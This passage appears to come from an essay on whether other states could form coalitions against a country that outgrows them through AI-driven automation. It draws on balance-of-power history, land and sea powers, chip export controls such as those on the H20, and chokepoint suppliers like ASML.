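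By the same rule, A buys 40 units. The coalition has 60 per cent of the world's income but only 35 units of arms, fewer than A. If B and C decided together, they would buy 60. They could reach that number by agreeing to split the cost of every unit in proportion to income, with B paying 35/60 and C 25/60. Each would then want the coalition to have 60 units in total.

The example exaggerates free riding, because real states also buy arms to defend their own borders or for wars in which their allies would not help. But a state may also hold back because a war between the other two could leave it the strongest of the three. If A attacks B while C stays out, A wins under the square law with about 19 units left, and C's 25 units can defeat them.

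That plan works only if A has no more than 43 units at the start. If A has 44, it can defeat B and then C. If A's forces double every year and the others' do not grow, A goes from 40 units to 44 in about seven weeks, so C's decision to wait could be based on a calculation that is out of date by the time the war begins.

### Time to form a coalition

Peacetime coalitions have often taken much longer than seven months to form. The German states united in 1871, but Britain, France and Russia did not complete the agreements that aligned them against Germany until 1907. Coalitions can form faster after a direct attack. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on joint action three weeks later.

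A rapid increase in factories would be a less obvious reason to unite than an invasion. Governments would have to notice that the leader was growing faster, agree that this was dangerous, and then share technology or combine their forces. If each step took six months, the response would take 18 months. A coalition could withstand this delay if its factories doubled every 15 months and the leader's every 12, but not if its members weren't adding factories at all.

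Kaufman and colleagues would expect governments to be unsure which state poses the main threat. In the example, C might fear B almost as much as A, because B has 35 per cent of world output and would probably dominate a world without A. Efforts to contain one potential hegemon can help another rise.

An existing alliance could skip much of the negotiation. Its members could agree in advance to share robot designs and chip supplies if any outside state's industry passed a certain size. This would probably be easier to agree on before anyone knew which state would lead.

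### What happened to earlier would-be hegemons

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will combine against any state that threatens to dominate them, so lasting hegemonies should be rare. Its evidence comes mostly from modern Europe. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight case studies from other places and earlier times, including Assyria, ancient India and China, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before 1800. These systems repeatedly produced hegemony rather than balance.

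Kaufman and colleagues discuss several ways balancing can fail. Distant states can leave the fighting to the aspiring hegemon's neighbours, and those neighbours may submit to avoid destruction. The hegemon can also reward states that stay out or bribe officials in states that resist. Copying its methods is difficult because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it.

Conquest is easier to sustain when each conquered territory adds to the conqueror's strength. Ancient empires needed local people to farm, pay taxes and refrain from rebellion. A captured factory that runs itself needs no local workers, so conquest might yield more in an automated economy if the conqueror could take control of the software. The original owners would have good reason to install a means of disabling the factory.

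In Europe, new powers from outside the old core, such as Russia and the United States, repeatedly helped restore the balance of power. A contest that already includes the whole world has no outside powers left to do this.

The eight case studies include some of history's best-known empires, so they are better evidence that balancing can fail than of how often it does. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* reviews four books on the subject and finds strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. In a 2009 Duck of Minerva post about the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Nexon concluded that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive, though there was a case for keeping a weaker one.

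Balancing also seems to depend on whether the leading state is a land or sea power. Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. They also did not balance against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world.

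*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) covered five centuries and found that more concentrated power at sea led to fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

A country that outgrew the rest in the way Davidson describes would be more like a sea power than a land power. It would sell useful machines and take no territory, so other states might prefer to trade with it rather than oppose it. By the time it no longer needed their markets, they might be too weak to resist. If it needed their ore, land or energy sooner, it would be more like a land power, and the European record would be a better guide to how they would respond.

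Even the European pattern leaves little time to form a coalition when growth is fast. States that balanced only against a land power close to hegemony could wait, because such a power usually took years or decades to get that close. In the three-state example, A produces as much as the other two combined when it reaches 50 per cent of world output, so a coalition that formed only at that point would already have lost its advantage in output.

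### Export controls and key suppliers

Davidson thinks the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips. These controls limit how many chips a follower has but do little to stop it from learning how to use them.

The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, more than two years after the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to Forethought, its developers copied training techniques from American companies and improved on them. The controls had therefore not prevented the techniques from spreading. But DeepSeek trained the underlying model on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with the first version of the rules, so its success is weak evidence about tighter controls. We also cannot tell from one good model how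 many more DeepSeek could have trained, or how many customers it could have served, with unrestricted access to chips.

Suppose that controls leave a follower with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have, which sets it back two doublings. If its supply then grows as fast as the leader's, the disadvantage stays at four to one. If its own chip industry doubles every 12 months while the leader's doubles every 18, the follower catches up after six years. Controls can encourage such growth by giving domestic chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought foreign chips.

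Commercial interests can also weaken controls, as Davidson's argument would suggest. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. Keeping chips from a rival for many years would require successive governments to accept the lost revenue.

The rival may control something the leader needs. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements, and some foreign carmakers halted production because they lacked rare-earth magnets. China also supplies many drone parts, so in an automated arms race, restrictions on chips could lead it to restrict motors and batteries, slowing both sides.

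A state that controls an essential input can have far more influence than its size suggests. Suppose C produces only 25 per cent of world output but is the sole source of a component that every factory needs, and A would take two years to develop its own. If C stops supplying A while B and C double their output every year, their combined output grows from 1.5 to six times A's over those two years. If A has stockpiled enough components for one more doubling, their combined output reaches only three times A's.

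Instead of siding with B, C could sell to both sides and raise its price, or wait for whichever offered better terms. ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has this kind of bargaining power. A leader with much better AI might eventually design its own machines, but it would still have to build the factories and find suppliers for thousands of parts. In the meantime, the leader's rivals could offer ASML a larger share of the profits.
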